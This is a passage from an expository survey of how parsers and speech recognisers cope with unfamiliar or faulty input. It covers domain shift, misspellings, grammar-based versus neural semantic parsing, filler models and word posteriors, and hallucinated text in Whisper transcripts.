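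Reranking and self-training helped less on text that was less like newspaper writing. On Switchboard, a collection of transcribed telephone conversations, the parser trained on the Journal scored 74.0, and the two methods together raised this only to 77.0. McClosky and colleagues expected that training on conversations and special handling of hesitations would help dramatically.

### Whether a fall of six points is graceful

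The average score of Charniak's parser fell gradually, from 89.7 on newspapers to 82.9 on the general prose of the Brown corpus and 74.0 on telephone conversations. The decline looks steeper when measured by the shortfall from 100, which rose by two thirds between newspapers and the Brown corpus, from 10.3 to 17.1.

The F score is also a generous measure of whether a parser understood a sentence. If the right tree for "The bank bought the company with the debt" is the one in which the company has the debt, it contains seven brackets:

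- the whole sentence
- the verb phrase
- "the bank"
- "the company"
- "the company with the debt"
- "with the debt"
- "the debt"

The toy parser chose the other tree, which contains all of these except the fifth. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 86% and its F score is 92. The parser is wrong about what the bank bought, yet it scores higher on this sentence than Charniak's parser averaged on Wall Street Journal text. This is possible because brackets around phrases like "the bank" are easy to get right and count as much as the ones that determine the meaning.

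An average also doesn't show how errors are spread across sentences. McClosky and colleagues compared their self-trained newspaper parser with the Brown-trained one on the same Brown sentences. The F score between the two was 88.0, and they produced identical trees for 44.9% of the sentences. If the other 55% were similar in length, the two parsers' trees for those sentences differed in roughly a fifth of their brackets.

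A parser's high average score on Wall Street Journal text is weak evidence of what it has learned or how well it will parse other text. Fong and Berwick retrained a parser on a treebank in which they had moved the verb behind its object in every other sentence, an arrangement that no known language uses. Its F score on the usual test sentences dropped only from 88.2 to 87.7. They suggest that the test is easy because Wall Street Journal sentences are so similar, and they got nearly the same scores with as little as a tenth of the training data.

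### One misspelled word

Mistakes can also make familiar text unfamiliar to a parser. Kakkonen (2008), in *Robustness Evaluation of Two CCG, a PCFG and a Link Grammar Parsers*, called a parser robust if it gives a misspelled sentence the same analysis as the correct version, so the test needs no hand-drawn parse trees. Kakkonen took 19 sentences from a web page and made 443 versions of them with one, two or three misspelled words each. None of the misspellings was a real word.

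The table shows how often each parser's analysis stayed the same. "Structure" means the links between words were identical, and "structure and labels" means the links' names, such as subject or object, also matched. The first three parsers are statistical, and the Link Grammar parser uses a grammar of permitted links between words.

| Parser | Structure: 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors | Structure and labels: 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors |
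|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&C | 72.9% | 62.8% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 14.9% |
| StatCCG | 72.5% | 41.5% | 30.9% | 58.8% | 27.7% | 20.2% |
| Stanford | 71.0% | 42.6% | 25.5% | 29.4% | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| Link Grammar | 40.4% | 22.3% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 20.2% | 3.2% |

The sentences averaged 16 words, and a single typing error changed the best parser's analysis about four times in ten. Often the change was small, affecting only the label on the misspelled word. However, a parser that made the same mistake with and without the typing error would count as robust.

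C&C was the only parser of the four that ever returned nothing. It failed on the correct version in 23 of the 255 pairs with one error. Kakkonen considered this "a serious robustness flaw" and counted the 23 as failures, which reduced the parser's score for structure and labels from 66.8% to 60.8%. The measure therefore penalizes a blank exactly as much as a wrong tree, as the 1993 ATIS scoring did. Kakkonen made an exception only for parsers meant to check grammar, for which a refusal can be the right answer. (Since all 443 versions came from 19 originals, the 23 blanks probably go back to very few sentences.)

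### Attempts to recover a warning

A treebank grammar hardly ever rejects an ungrammatical sentence, so Wagner and Foster (2009), in *The effect of correcting grammatical errors on parse probabilities*, asked whether the probability of the best tree could help to identify such sentences. They parsed 1,132 real sentences with errors and a corrected version of each. The correction had the more probable tree in 853 pairs (75%), and in 414 of the 504 pairs of equal length (82%). Equal-length pairs from learners of English gave almost the same result.

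Errors usually lower the probability a parser assigns to a sentence, but detecting errors this way requires a correct version for comparison, and a user who has one doesn't need the detector. Wagner and Foster describe two ways around this. Lee and Seneff (2006) generated candidate corrections by changing articles, prepositions, auxiliaries and word endings, then checked whether any scored better than the original. Foster and colleagues (2008) trained the same parser once on a normal treebank and once on a treebank containing errors, and used the difference between the two probabilities. Both methods compare probabilities for the same sentence or similar ones, which removes most of the influence of length and vocabulary.

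Neither method is likely to help if the error makes a sentence more probable. When Wagner and Foster deleted words from sentences in the British National Corpus, the probability fell in only 41% of cases. They also mention a learner who said "I am prepared for the exam" but meant "I am preparing for the exam". What the learner said is correct English, so there is no reason to expect it to have a low probability.

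Another approach is to run two parsers and distrust the sentences on which they disagree. Fong and Berwick's results allow a small test of this. They gave two parsers eight sentences containing the word "read" and checked whether each parser's part-of-speech tag would lead to the right pronunciation ("reed" or "red"). Each parser got four right. They disagreed on two sentences, and in both cases one of them was wrong. But they agreed on the other six, and both were wrong on three of those, including "Have the girls read the paper?" Both parsers had learned from the same 40,000 newspaper sentences, which probably explains the shared mistakes. Eight sentences are too few to show how often parsers agree on a wrong answer.

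Researchers have also tried to predict a parser's accuracy on text for which nobody has drawn the correct trees. Ravi, Knight and Soricut did this in 2008 for the reranking parser that McClosky and colleagues used. They combined features of the text with features of the parser's output, and one feature was the F score between its trees and those of Bikel's parser. *Automatic Prediction of the Performance of Every Parser* (2024) extends the comparison to a whole set of parsers, and gives each one the average of its F scores against all the others:

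CF₁(p) = (1 / (|P| − 1)) × Σ F₁(p, pᵢ)

Here P is the set of parsers, |P| is their number, and the sum runs over every parser pᵢ other than p. A parser scores well on this measure if it agrees with the others, so if most of them learned from the same newspaper, a parser that handled unfamiliar text better than the rest would score worse.

Sekine had found a simpler predictor, cross-entropy, calculated from the rule counts. It measures how poorly a model of one genre predicts the rules of another, on average. For press reports it was 5.13 with a press model and 5.55 with a romance model, and Sekine observed that parsing generally got worse as cross-entropy rose. However, the calculation used annotated trees from both genres, and someone about to parse a new kind of text usually has none for that text.

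A parser's accuracy on a whole collection should be easier to predict than its errors on single sentences, because the differences in length and vocabulary that make one sentence's probability unreliable tend to even out over thousands of sentences. Given a predicted score of 83, a hospital could decide not to use a parser trained on newspaper text on its records, or to pay for annotation first. If it used the parser anyway, the prediction wouldn't show which trees were wrong.

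### What language models have changed

A neural language model assigns a probability to a string of words without building a tree, and current ones learn from vastly more text than any treebank contains. One might therefore expect sentence probability to be a usable warning. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two models, the small GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B, on five English collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

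When the researchers pooled all the sentences, the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical ones overlapped heavily. They measured the separation by the area under a curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. Neither model got above 0.75, however they adjusted the score. Dividing by sentence length helped a little, as the toy example would suggest.

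When they instead compared each ungrammatical sentence with a nearly identical correct one, the models preferred the correct one about 80% of the time. Wagner and Foster got a similar figure, 82%, from a 2006 parser on pairs of equal length, though with different test sentences. The models are sensitive to errors when they compare paired sentences, but a threshold on single sentences detects errors poorly.

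Hu and colleagues argue that this follows from what the probability of a sentence is. In their account, it depends on how likely anyone is to want to express the message and on whether the writer made an error in expressing it:

P(sentence) = Σ P(sentence | message, error or not) × P(error or not | message) × P(message)

with the sum taken over all possible messages, with and without an error. The last factor can outweigh the others. GPT-2 gave the correct "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the incorrect "The moon emerge", because people on Earth have far more occasion to write about one moon. A better model would still have good reason to rank unusual statements low. If they are right, more training data will not repair the alarm, since the trouble comes from what people write about.

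Hu and colleagues also do not think the number should be zero for ungrammatical sentences, because a model in real use has to cope with them. They reject the simpler method of asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical. A model may answer wrongly because it does not know what the word "grammatical" means, not because it misunderstands sentence structure.

A detector with an AUC of 0.75 can still raise mostly false alarms. At one threshold, it might catch roughly 70% of faulty sentences while also rejecting 35% of sound ones. If 4% of sentences are faulty, as in the earlier estimate for the British National Corpus, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. The English Resource Grammar's refusals in 2004 did about as well.

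The comparison may be a little unfair to the language models, because some of the test collections contain deliberately implausible sentences, which are less common in ordinary text. Grammaticality is also only a proxy for what a user wants to know, which is whether the model interpreted the sentence correctly. A model can interpret "The moon emerge" correctly and misread a grammatical sentence, so even a perfect detector of bad grammar would miss many of the silent errors in this section, such as Fong and Berwick's parser attaching the water to the milk.

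## A hand-written grammar and trained parsers compared on the same sentences

A strict grammar and a trained parser usually build different structures. To compare them directly, researchers trained parsers to produce the same kind of graph of a sentence's meaning that the English Resource Grammar produces. Both then parse the same sentences, with the same target graphs.

In the graph for "The drug was introduced in West Germany this year", most words have their own node. Other nodes represent things that no single word expresses, such as the passive. Labelled links join the nodes, and the one from "introduce" to "drug" shows that the drug is the thing introduced. The usual score, SMATCH, pairs the nodes of a parser's graph with those of a reference graph to get the most matches, then calculates an F score over nodes and links.

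### Scores on newspaper text

Chen, Sun and Wan (2018), in *Accurate SHRG-Based Semantic Parsing*, reported that a trained parser had become as accurate as parsers guided by the grammar. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Knowledge-Intensive and Data-Intensive Models for English Resource Semantic Parsing*, made a more detailed comparison between the grammar, run with a program called ACE, and their own neural parser, which contains no grammar rules. The neural parser labels each word with the nodes it contributes, then scores the possible links between nodes. They trained it on 35,314 *Wall Street Journal* sentences, and it also used a network trained on a billion words of text without graphs.

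On 1,474 other sentences from the newspaper, the neural parser scored 95.05. ACE found no analysis for slightly more than 1% of the sentences. It scored 94.61 on the rest, or 93.69 if its failures counted as empty graphs.

In *Towards Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Graph Semantic Parsing via Uncertainty*, Lin, Liu and Shang (2022) further trained T5, a pre-trained language model from Google, to write out each graph as a string of text. It scored 96.54, while ACE scored 90.94 in the same test, even with its failures excluded. Both papers used ACE and the same edition of the data, so a worse grammar cannot explain why ACE scored almost four points lower in the second. Cao and colleagues attribute the differences between their figures and earlier ones to different scoring tools, while Lin and colleagues say that nobody could reproduce the higher ACE scores. The T5 parser beat ACE on either figure,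 by 1.9 to 5.6 points.

### Sentences missing from the test

*The ERG at MRP 2019* (Oepen and Flickinger, 2019) explains how annotators choose the reference graphs from the grammar's own analyses. The grammar produces every analysis it allows, and software picks out the points on which the analyses differ, such as whether "crop" is a noun or a verb. The annotator settles these points until one analysis is left, or records that none is right. A sentence that the grammar cannot analyse correctly therefore gets no reference graph. Cao and colleagues mention in a footnote that about 11% of the sentences are missing for this kind of reason.

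Flickinger reports that the same version of the grammar refused 4% of *Wall Street Journal* sentences and gave unconfirmed analyses for another 8%. These figures suggest that the filter removes about twice as many silent errors as refusals.

This helps the grammar in three ways. For nearly every sentence left in the test, the right graph is among the grammar's candidates, so most of its remaining errors come from choosing the wrong one. The trained parser has no such guarantee. Leaving out the sentences the grammar refused also helps it. If that 4% were in the test and were of average length, their empty graphs would lower the grammar's score by about two points. The trained parser would lose as much only if it scored below about 50 on those sentences. Nobody can estimate the effect of the other 8%, because there is nothing to score either parser against.

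The third advantage comes from the grammar's conventions for naming nodes, which trained parsers must learn from examples. Oepen and Flickinger ran the grammar alongside the entries in a 2019 competition for parsers that produce meaning graphs. In one of the two formats based on the grammar, it scored 98.7 for node labels, against 94.9 for the best trained parser. For the links, which record who did what to whom, the best trained parser scored higher, with 92.5 against the grammar's 91.2. Oepen and Flickinger, who both worked on the grammar, accept that comparing some parts of the graph may favour the grammar.

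One effect goes in the other direction. Trained parsers learn from the same filtered collection, so they see few examples of the constructions that the grammar lacks.

### Which constructions each kind of parser gets wrong

Overall scores conceal large differences between constructions. The table shows the percentage of cases that each parser got right on the newspaper test.

| Construction | Grammar | Neural parser, 2021 | T5 parser, 2022 |
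|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds and names ("pilot union", "Donald Trump") | 80.6 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Words with all their arguments | 87.0 | 84.7 | 90.7 |
| Third argument of a verb ("gave them *to a new bureaucracy*") | 82.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |
| Verbs with particles ("set up") | 84.7 | 79.0 | 89.5 |
| Nouns with all their arguments | 92.4 | 90.6 | 91.8 |

In 2021 the neural parser was better at compounds and names, and the grammar was better at working out which phrases belong to which verb. A year later the T5 parser had overtaken the grammar on almost everything. Lin and colleagues still describe third arguments as a weakness of T5, which they attribute to how rare these arguments are in the training data. But their table gives the grammar 85.63 on third arguments and 87.88 on verbs with particles, where the 2021 paper gives 82.63 and 81.88. Each pair differs by one digit, and most of the grammar's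 other scores are the same in both papers, so these look like copying mistakes. By the 2021 figures, the grammar led T5 only on nouns.

For three constructions, Cao and colleagues also tested 100 sentences each from outside the newspaper, taken from Linguee, a website of translated text. A linguistics student marked the correct arguments to serve as the reference, which avoids the filter. The percentages they report for the grammar match whole numbers of sentences only if the grammar returned a graph for 87, 90 and 98 of the 100, which gives the following counts.

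| Construction | Grammar: no analysis | Grammar: wrong | Grammar: right | Neural parser: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally baked her sister a cake" | 13 | 11 | 76 | 93 |
| "The audience laughed Bob off the stage" | 10 | 53 | 37 | 55 |
| "Frank dug his way out of prison" | 2 | 91 | 7 | 4 |
| All | 25 | 155 | 120 | 152 |

On these 300 sentences, the grammar refused 25 times and still made about as many silent errors as the neural parser, 155 to 148. The clearest case is the last construction, where the grammar almost always returned a graph and almost always got the arguments wrong, probably because its ordinary rules can fit "his way" and "out of prison" into the sentence in some other way. Some of these errors may only be disagreements with the student about labels.

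The neural parser also depended on its training data, which contained 12 examples of the "laughed Bob off the stage" type and none of the "dug his way" type. Cao and colleagues found that adding more newspaper text hardly helped with such constructions, because they are rare in newspapers. The grammar's writers can add the missing pattern, but only one verb at a time.

A third test used 1,000 Wikipedia sentences covering ten difficult constructions, in which linguists had marked 17 types of link by hand. In sentences with an empty "it", such as "It is suggested that the flight was canceled", the grammar found 91% of the links and the neural parser 74%. For phrases like "each team facing other teams twice", the neural parser found 92% of the links inside the phrase and the grammar 61%. Both found almost none of the links between such phrases and the main clause. Those links span more than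 nine words on average.

The winner on Wikipedia depends on how the scorer treats a refusal. If links in unparsed sentences count as missed, the neural parser leads on 11 of the 17 types, the grammar leads on 5, and they tie on one. If the scorer leaves those sentences out for the grammar, the grammar leads on 9 and the neural parser on 8. The second count favors the grammar, because the neural parser's score still includes the sentences that the grammar could not parse. The gap between the two counts also reflects how often the grammar refused. For one construction, about an eighth of the links were in sentences it could not parse, compared with just over 1% of sentences on the filtered newspaper test.

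### A children's novel

The 2019 competition included 100 sentences from *The Little Prince*, which are much shorter than newspaper sentences and very different in style. The trained parsers had learned from newspaper text. The table gives F scores for the two formats based on the grammar, EDS (the graph described above) and DM (which links the words of the sentence directly).

| Parser | EDS, all test data | EDS, *Little Prince* | DM, all test data | DM, *Little Prince* |
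|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 95.2 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| Peking | 94.5 | 92.8 | 94.4 | 92.5 |
| SUDA–Alibaba | 91.8 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| HIT-SCIR | 90.7 | 89.8 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| SJTU–NICT | 89.9 | 91.2 | 95.5 | 94.9 |

The grammar scored higher on the novel, as expected with shorter sentences, while six of the eight scores for trained parsers fell. The grammar's lead over the best trained parser grew from less than one point in both formats to 3.1 points in EDS and 2.3 in DM. This supports the idea that hand-written rules transfer better to new kinds of text than trained ones, but the sample is only 100 sentences. Oepen and Flickinger say only that some entries "can seem to suffer" from the change of domain. The references also follow the grammar's conventions, so its naming advantage applies here too.

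The trained parsers lost at most 1.9 points on a novel, which is small compared with what older parsers lost on text other than newspaper articles. Their worst results on rare constructions, however, were very poor.

### Letting uncertainty decide between them

Since the two kinds of parser make different errors, a combination could do better than either. The obvious design copies METEO by running the grammar first and giving the trained parser only the sentences the grammar rejects. Lin and colleagues tried this with ACE and T5, and it scored 91.30, far below T5 alone. The grammar rejects few sentences in this test, and this design cannot detect its errors in the sentences it accepts.

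Their own method starts from T5 and consults the grammar when T5 is unsure. T5 first produces its five most probable graphs for a sentence. The program subtracts the probability of the second from that of the first, which gives a margin m. It converts the margin into a weight α between 0 and 1:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − b) / 0.1))

Here b is the margin at which the two sources of evidence count equally, and the researchers estimate it from a small set of held-out sentences. The program then gives each of the five graphs a cost and returns the cheapest:

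cost = α × (−log p) + (1 − α) × d / 0.1

where p is the probability that T5 gives the graph and d is its distance from the grammar's graph, such as 1 minus their SMATCH score. (The published formulas use the margin and SMATCH directly, which would reverse both preferences, so the signs here follow the paper's explanation instead.)

Suppose b is 0.3 and consider only the top two graphs, A and B. In both cases below, B is closer to the grammar's graph.

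| Case | Graph | p | d | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 unsure (m = 0.05, α = 0.08) | A | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| | B | 0.40 | 0.02 | **0.25** |
| T5 sure (m = 0.70, α = 0.98) | A | 0.80 | 0.10 | **0.24** |
| | B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.26 |

The program returns B, the graph closer to the grammar's, when T5's confidence is low, but the grammar has almost no influence when that confidence is high. The program never returns the grammar's own graph, so it can help only if T5's five candidates include a good one. Lin and colleagues found that they often did for rare constructions, even when T5's first choice was poor.

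On newspaper text, the combination raised the score from 96.54 to 97.01, which removes about a seventh of T5's remaining error. On the same text, accuracy on the third arguments of verbs rose from 83.1% to 84.6%, and on nouns with their arguments from 91.8% to 92.6%. Accuracy on names fell from 91.4% to 90.4%, perhaps because the grammar is weak on names and the method sometimes moved T5 towards the grammar's mistakes.

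The researchers also tried measuring uncertainty by entropy, which is how widely T5 spreads its probability over the five graphs, but the combined score was only 96.70. When they sorted the test sentences into groups of 50 by margin, the groups with larger margins tended to have better graphs, but entropy showed no such clear pattern. They suspect entropy works less well because T5 gives higher probabilities to short graphs, which tend to be worse. Sentence length distorted the probabilities of older parsers in a similar way.

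A single margin for a whole graph doesn't show where the parser is unsure. If a graph has 40 parts and the parser is 99% sure of each one independently, the whole graph has a probability of only 67%, but the parser may instead be sure of almost everything and doubtful about one link. *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) therefore estimates uncertainty for each node and link, so that the grammar's analysis can replace only the doubtful parts. Like the 2022 paper, it describes pre-trained parsers as strongest when they have plenty of annotated data but less able to generalise to unfamiliar text and rare constructions, where grammar-based parsers do better despite their lower average scores.

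In the 2022 method, the uncertainty only affects which graph the user receives. Every sentence still gets a graph, and nothing in it shows that T5's uncertainty was high or that the grammar produced a different graph. Users could have been shown the same margin to help them decide which graphs to check, at least on newspaper text, where Lin and colleagues showed that it tracks accuracy. A large distance between the two parsers' graphs might also be a warning. It should be more informative than a difference between two parsers trained on the same newspaper, because people wrote the grammar's rules. But T5 was trained on graphs that the grammar had produced, so the two may still share some errors.

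Some of the same researchers later studied supplying language models with solved examples. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Retrieval-Augmented Parsing for Complex Graphs by Exploiting Structure and Uncertainty* that choosing examples by sentence similarity can fail when the graphs are large and complex. It is uncertain how far the 2022 results apply to current language models, which are much larger than the 770-million-parameter version of T5 tested. But Lin and colleagues found that larger versions of T5 did no better on this task, so size alone may not remove the remaining errors.

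## Speech recognisers and the problem of rejecting bad input

Unlike a parser, which starts from written words, a speech recogniser starts from sound, which may contain a word it doesn't know, a remark meant for someone else, or no speech at all. For decades the standard design returned the best-fitting words in all of these cases, because it left out the probability of the sound itself, which would have shown how unusual the sound was.

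### The missing term

Given a stretch of sound X, the recogniser looks for the most probable word string W. Bayes' rule breaks that probability into three parts:

P(W | X) = P(W) × P(X | W) / P(X)

A language model, often a smoothed model of word pairs or triples, supplies P(W). An acoustic model supplies P(X | W), the probability that someone saying W would make this sound. P(X) is the probability of hearing the sound at all, from any source. It is the same for every candidate W, so it can't change which one wins, and the recogniser returns the W that maximises

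P(W) × P(X | W)

Parsers discard the probability of the sentence for the same reason.

Suppose a device recognises three equally likely commands. The table gives invented acoustic probabilities as exponents of ten, so −50 means 10⁻⁵⁰. The last column is for a fix described below.

| Sound | "next" | "back" | "stop" | Any speech sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user says "back" | −58 | −50 | −60 | −49 |
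| The user says "snack" | −66 | −62 | −64 | −51 |
| The user coughs | −93 | −90 | −91 | −84 |

The device carries out the "back" command all three times. It can't reject input simply because the winning score is low, since the acoustic probability shrinks with every hundredth of a second of sound. A user who took twice as long to say "back" might score −100, worse than the cough. In *Modelling out-of-vocabulary words for robust speech recognition*, Bazzi describes the "snack" case as normal for recognisers of the time, which replaced an unknown word with a similar-sounding one from their vocabulary.

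### Filler models

One repair is to estimate the missing term. A filler model accepts any sequence of speech sounds, whether or not they form a word, and its probability serves as a rough stand-in for P(X):

score = log P(X | W) − log P(X | filler)

Both probabilities cover the same stretch of sound, so the effect of length largely cancels. In the example, the score for "back" is −1 when the user says "back", −11 for "snack" and −6 for the cough. A cutoff of −4 would accept the first and refuse the other two. The score is normally below zero because the filler can also use the sounds of "back", so it nearly always fits at least as well as the word does.

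The cough sounds less like "back" than "snack" does, but it gets a better score because other speech sounds also fit the cough badly. With a cutoff of −8, the device would reject "snack" and obey the cough. Developers can add models of coughs, breathing and background noise, but these help only with the kinds of noise they thought to include.

Bazzi and Glass, in *Modeling Out-of-Vocabulary Words for Robust Speech Recognition*, put the filler inside the vocabulary as a generic word. The language model predicts it like any other word, and a model of which speech sounds tend to follow each other keeps it from matching just anything. The recogniser chooses the generic word over a known word w when

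P(generic | previous words) × P(X | sounds) > P(w | previous words) × P(X | w)

In the example, the filler scores ten times higher than "back" even when the speaker does say "back", so the filler must be made at least ten times less probable than "back" or the device will refuse correct commands. The advantage of this design is that the recogniser can refuse part of a sentence, keeping the words it recognises and marking the rest as a gap.

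### Word posteriors

The other main repair uses the competing hypotheses. A recogniser considers many word strings for each utterance, and the share of the total probability that goes to strings containing a word w is the word's posterior:

P(w | X) ≈ (sum of P(W) × P(X | W) over competing strings that contain w) / (the same sum over all competing strings)

Suppose a speech recogniser gives "set alarm for ten minutes" 60% of the total probability, "set alarm for two minutes" 30% and "get alarm for ten minutes" 10%. Then "minutes" has a posterior probability of 100%, "set" 90% and "ten" 70%, so the program could ask the user to confirm only the number.

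The denominator covers only word strings, so it approximates P(X) less well than the filler does. In the example with three commands, "back" gets a posterior of nearly 100% when the user says it, but it also gets 99% when the input is "snack" and 91% when it is the cough. Acoustic models exaggerate differences because they treat each hundredth of a second as independent evidence, so developers usually raise the acoustic probabilities to a power below one before computing the posteriors. With a power of 0.1, the three posteriors become 79%, 49% and 44%, and a cutoff of 60% would accept "back" and reject the other two.

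Rejecting input with a low adjusted posterior would fail on a sound that resembled only one command. If the user called to a colleague named Jack, and the scores were −70 for "next", −55 for "back" and −72 for "stop", the adjusted posterior for "back" would be 95%, higher than when the user actually says "back". A posterior measures how clearly one candidate beats the others, so it can be high even when all of them are wrong.

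Commercial software combined these ideas. Nuance's *Robust parsing grammars* explains how an application picks out phrases such as "from Twickenham" and "on Sunday" and lets a "filler rule" cover the words in between. Each piece of information has its own confidence score, which the application uses to decide whether to accept it, check it with the caller, or discard it and ask again. The ATIS scoring did not allow for checking doubtful answers.

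All of these scores depend on models trained on particular speech. *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) deals with a later kind of estimator, a separate model trained to judge the recogniser's output. This estimator is more reliable than the recogniser's own probabilities, but developers often train both on the same data, and both can get much worse when the sound and the wording are unfamiliar. The researchers took a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, and improved its confidence estimates on public talks and telephone calls by using its own transcripts of the new speech and a language model for the new domain. As with McClosky's parser, the remedy was more data from outside the original set, though nobody had to transcribe it by hand.

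### Clarissa, a recogniser for trained users

A developer can also limit bad input by restricting what the language model allows. Clarissa, a program that NASA researchers installed on the International Space Station in January 2005, read procedures aloud and let astronauts move through them with spoken commands such as "go to step five point three". Hockey and Rayner (2005), in *Comparison of Grammar-Based and Statistical Language Models Trained on the Same Data*, give three reasons for using a grammar. They had no training data at the start, the users were experts who would have time to learn what the program understood, and the microphone would stay open, so the program would pick up speech not meant for it. They described the evidence that grammars coped better with an open microphone as "folklore".

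To test the choice, they built two recognisers from the same 3,297 example commands. For the first, they parsed the examples with a general English grammar they had developed over about ten projects, kept the rules the examples used, and estimated a probability for each rule. The second used a conventional statistical model of short word sequences, with classes for numbers, times and objects the program could display. Both language models therefore had probabilities from the corpus, but the first gave zero probability to any word string outside its grammar.

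Another program turned the recognised speech into a set of basic meanings, such as "set alarm", "5" and "minutes". It estimated how likely a meaning a was, given a feature f of the utterance, by counting in the training data:

p(a | f) = (utterances with both f and a + 1) / (utterances with f + 2)

The system then added meanings in order of probability, skipping any that conflicted with those it already had, and stopped when the next meaning's probability fell below a cutoff. If no meaning reached the cutoff, the system had no interpretation to act on.

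The test used 8,158 commands. The table shows the best version of each recogniser, and the program's best result with a perfect transcript and the same features as the grammar version.

| Input | Rejected | Wrongly interpreted | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar-based recogniser | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Statistical recogniser | 1.6% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Perfect transcript | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

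The grammar cut the total error by more than a third but did not make failures easier to see. With either recogniser, the program rejected only about one in six of the commands it got wrong. Unlike a parser's grammar, a recogniser's grammar only restricts what the recogniser can output, so the recogniser can still turn an utterance outside the grammar into the nearest command inside it.

Hockey and Rayner attribute part of the grammar's lead to better transcription and most of the rest to features of grammatical structure, which the statistical version could not use. The general grammar also included knowledge from earlier projects that the statistical model could not learn from 3,297 examples, so the two recognisers did not start out quite equal.

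The test included only commands that made sense for Clarissa, so it did not measure how well either recogniser would ignore a conversation between two astronauts picked up by the open microphone.

The speakers were mostly the system's own developers, because the researchers could not get enough of the astronauts' time. The researchers had also collected data from people who had never used the program, but set it aside as a poor guide because the astronauts scored "enormously better" than nearly all of them. They judged the developers to be closer to the astronauts, who learned quickly although none of them used Clarissa for more than an hour. This was a reasonable way to predict how the program would work in space, but it means the 6.0% describes people who already knew what they could say. Hockey and Rayner limit their conclusion to "this kind of task".

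### The same comparison with beginners

*A Methodology for Comparing Grammar-Based and Robust Approaches to Speech Understanding*, by Rayner, Bouillon and colleagues, compares a grammar-based and a robust recogniser, both built from the same 575 sentences. Twelve English speakers with almost no training read ten sample sentences, then played a doctor questioning a patient with a headache through a program that translated the questions into French and Japanese. Of the 870 questions they asked, 417 were within the grammar's coverage and 453 were outside it.

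| Error | Within coverage: grammar | Within coverage: statistical | Outside coverage: grammar | Outside coverage: statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words wrong | 5.7% | 12.7% | 57.5% | 47.8% |
| Questions misunderstood | 18.5% | 28.1% | 87.9% | 89.0% |

The grammar-based recogniser was clearly better on questions its grammar covered. On the others, the statistical recogniser got more words right but hardly ever the right meaning, so being able to transcribe any sentence helped it very little. Overall, the grammar-based recogniser misunderstood 54.6% of the questions and the statistical one 59.8%, so neither would be much use to a beginner.

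The case for the grammar depends on how often the user stays within its coverage. If a practised user did so 90% of the time, and the error rates in the table held, the grammar version would misunderstand 25% of the questions and the statistical version 34%. Speakers did move towards staying within coverage. The program could help them by suggesting sentences the grammar covered that resembled what they had just said. Among speakers who had this help, the grammar's error rate fell from 63.1% in the first quarter of a session to 45.9% in the last, while the statistical recogniser's fell from 64.1% to 56.0%. Without the help, both improved by roughly seven or eight points. The program found its suggestions by running the statistical recogniser on the question, so the grammar version still needed that recogniser to help users learn its coverage.

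Rayner and colleagues report an earlier experiment with a different program, in which Knight and colleagues (2001) found the hand-written grammar better at understanding experienced users. The statistical recogniser did clearly better with new users who were trying out different phrasings. But both did very badly with the new users, and it was unclear exactly what data had been used to write the grammar.

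In the headache experiment, the user guarded against silent errors. Before translating, the program turned its interpretation back into English and showed it to the doctor, who could cancel a question it had misunderstood. In the evaluation, an English speaker decided which of these paraphrases were acceptable. At most 0.5% of all the questions then led to a translation that the judges rated as bad, even though more than half had failed at the recognition stage.

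### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, has no separate language and acoustic models. A single network writes the transcript one piece at a time:

P(W | X) = P(w₁ | X) × P(w₂ | w₁, X) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, X) × …

Each factor's probabilities for the possible next pieces add up to 100%, however strange the sound is. "End of transcript" is one of the options, so the network can return nothing, but only if it has learned in training when to do so. The formula also doesn't require the words to resemble the sound. Partway through a sentence, the network may be able to predict the next word from the previous words alone.

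A classical recogniser can transcribe "snack" as "back", while Whisper can add a whole sentence that nobody said, which researchers call a hallucination. In one recording, a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added an instruction to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl.

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings twice through OpenAI's service in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers picked out recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the speaker had said, and checked them by hand. They found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. They counted 38% of the invented passages as harmful because they described violence, made up names, relationships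 or illnesses, or imitated a video presenter or a website. The true rate of invention was probably higher, since the search would have missed any invented passage that appeared in both transcripts.

Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the others (1.2%). Their recordings had more time without speech, 41% against 15% on average, and a statistical model linked both longer pauses and more words to a higher risk. A pause gives Whisper sound with no words in it, which is the cough problem again. Other services reacted to pauses differently. For a study of six services, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, had to change Microsoft's default settings because it stopped transcribing during long ones. Transcripts from October 2023 had word error rates 6 to 10 points higher for speakers with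 aphasia on all six services. (The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.)

When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test on the 187 recordings in December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12, probably because OpenAI had updated it. They found no invented text when they ran the same recordings through five other companies' services, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not show whether the other services invented text on other recordings.

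### Whether other recognisers do it

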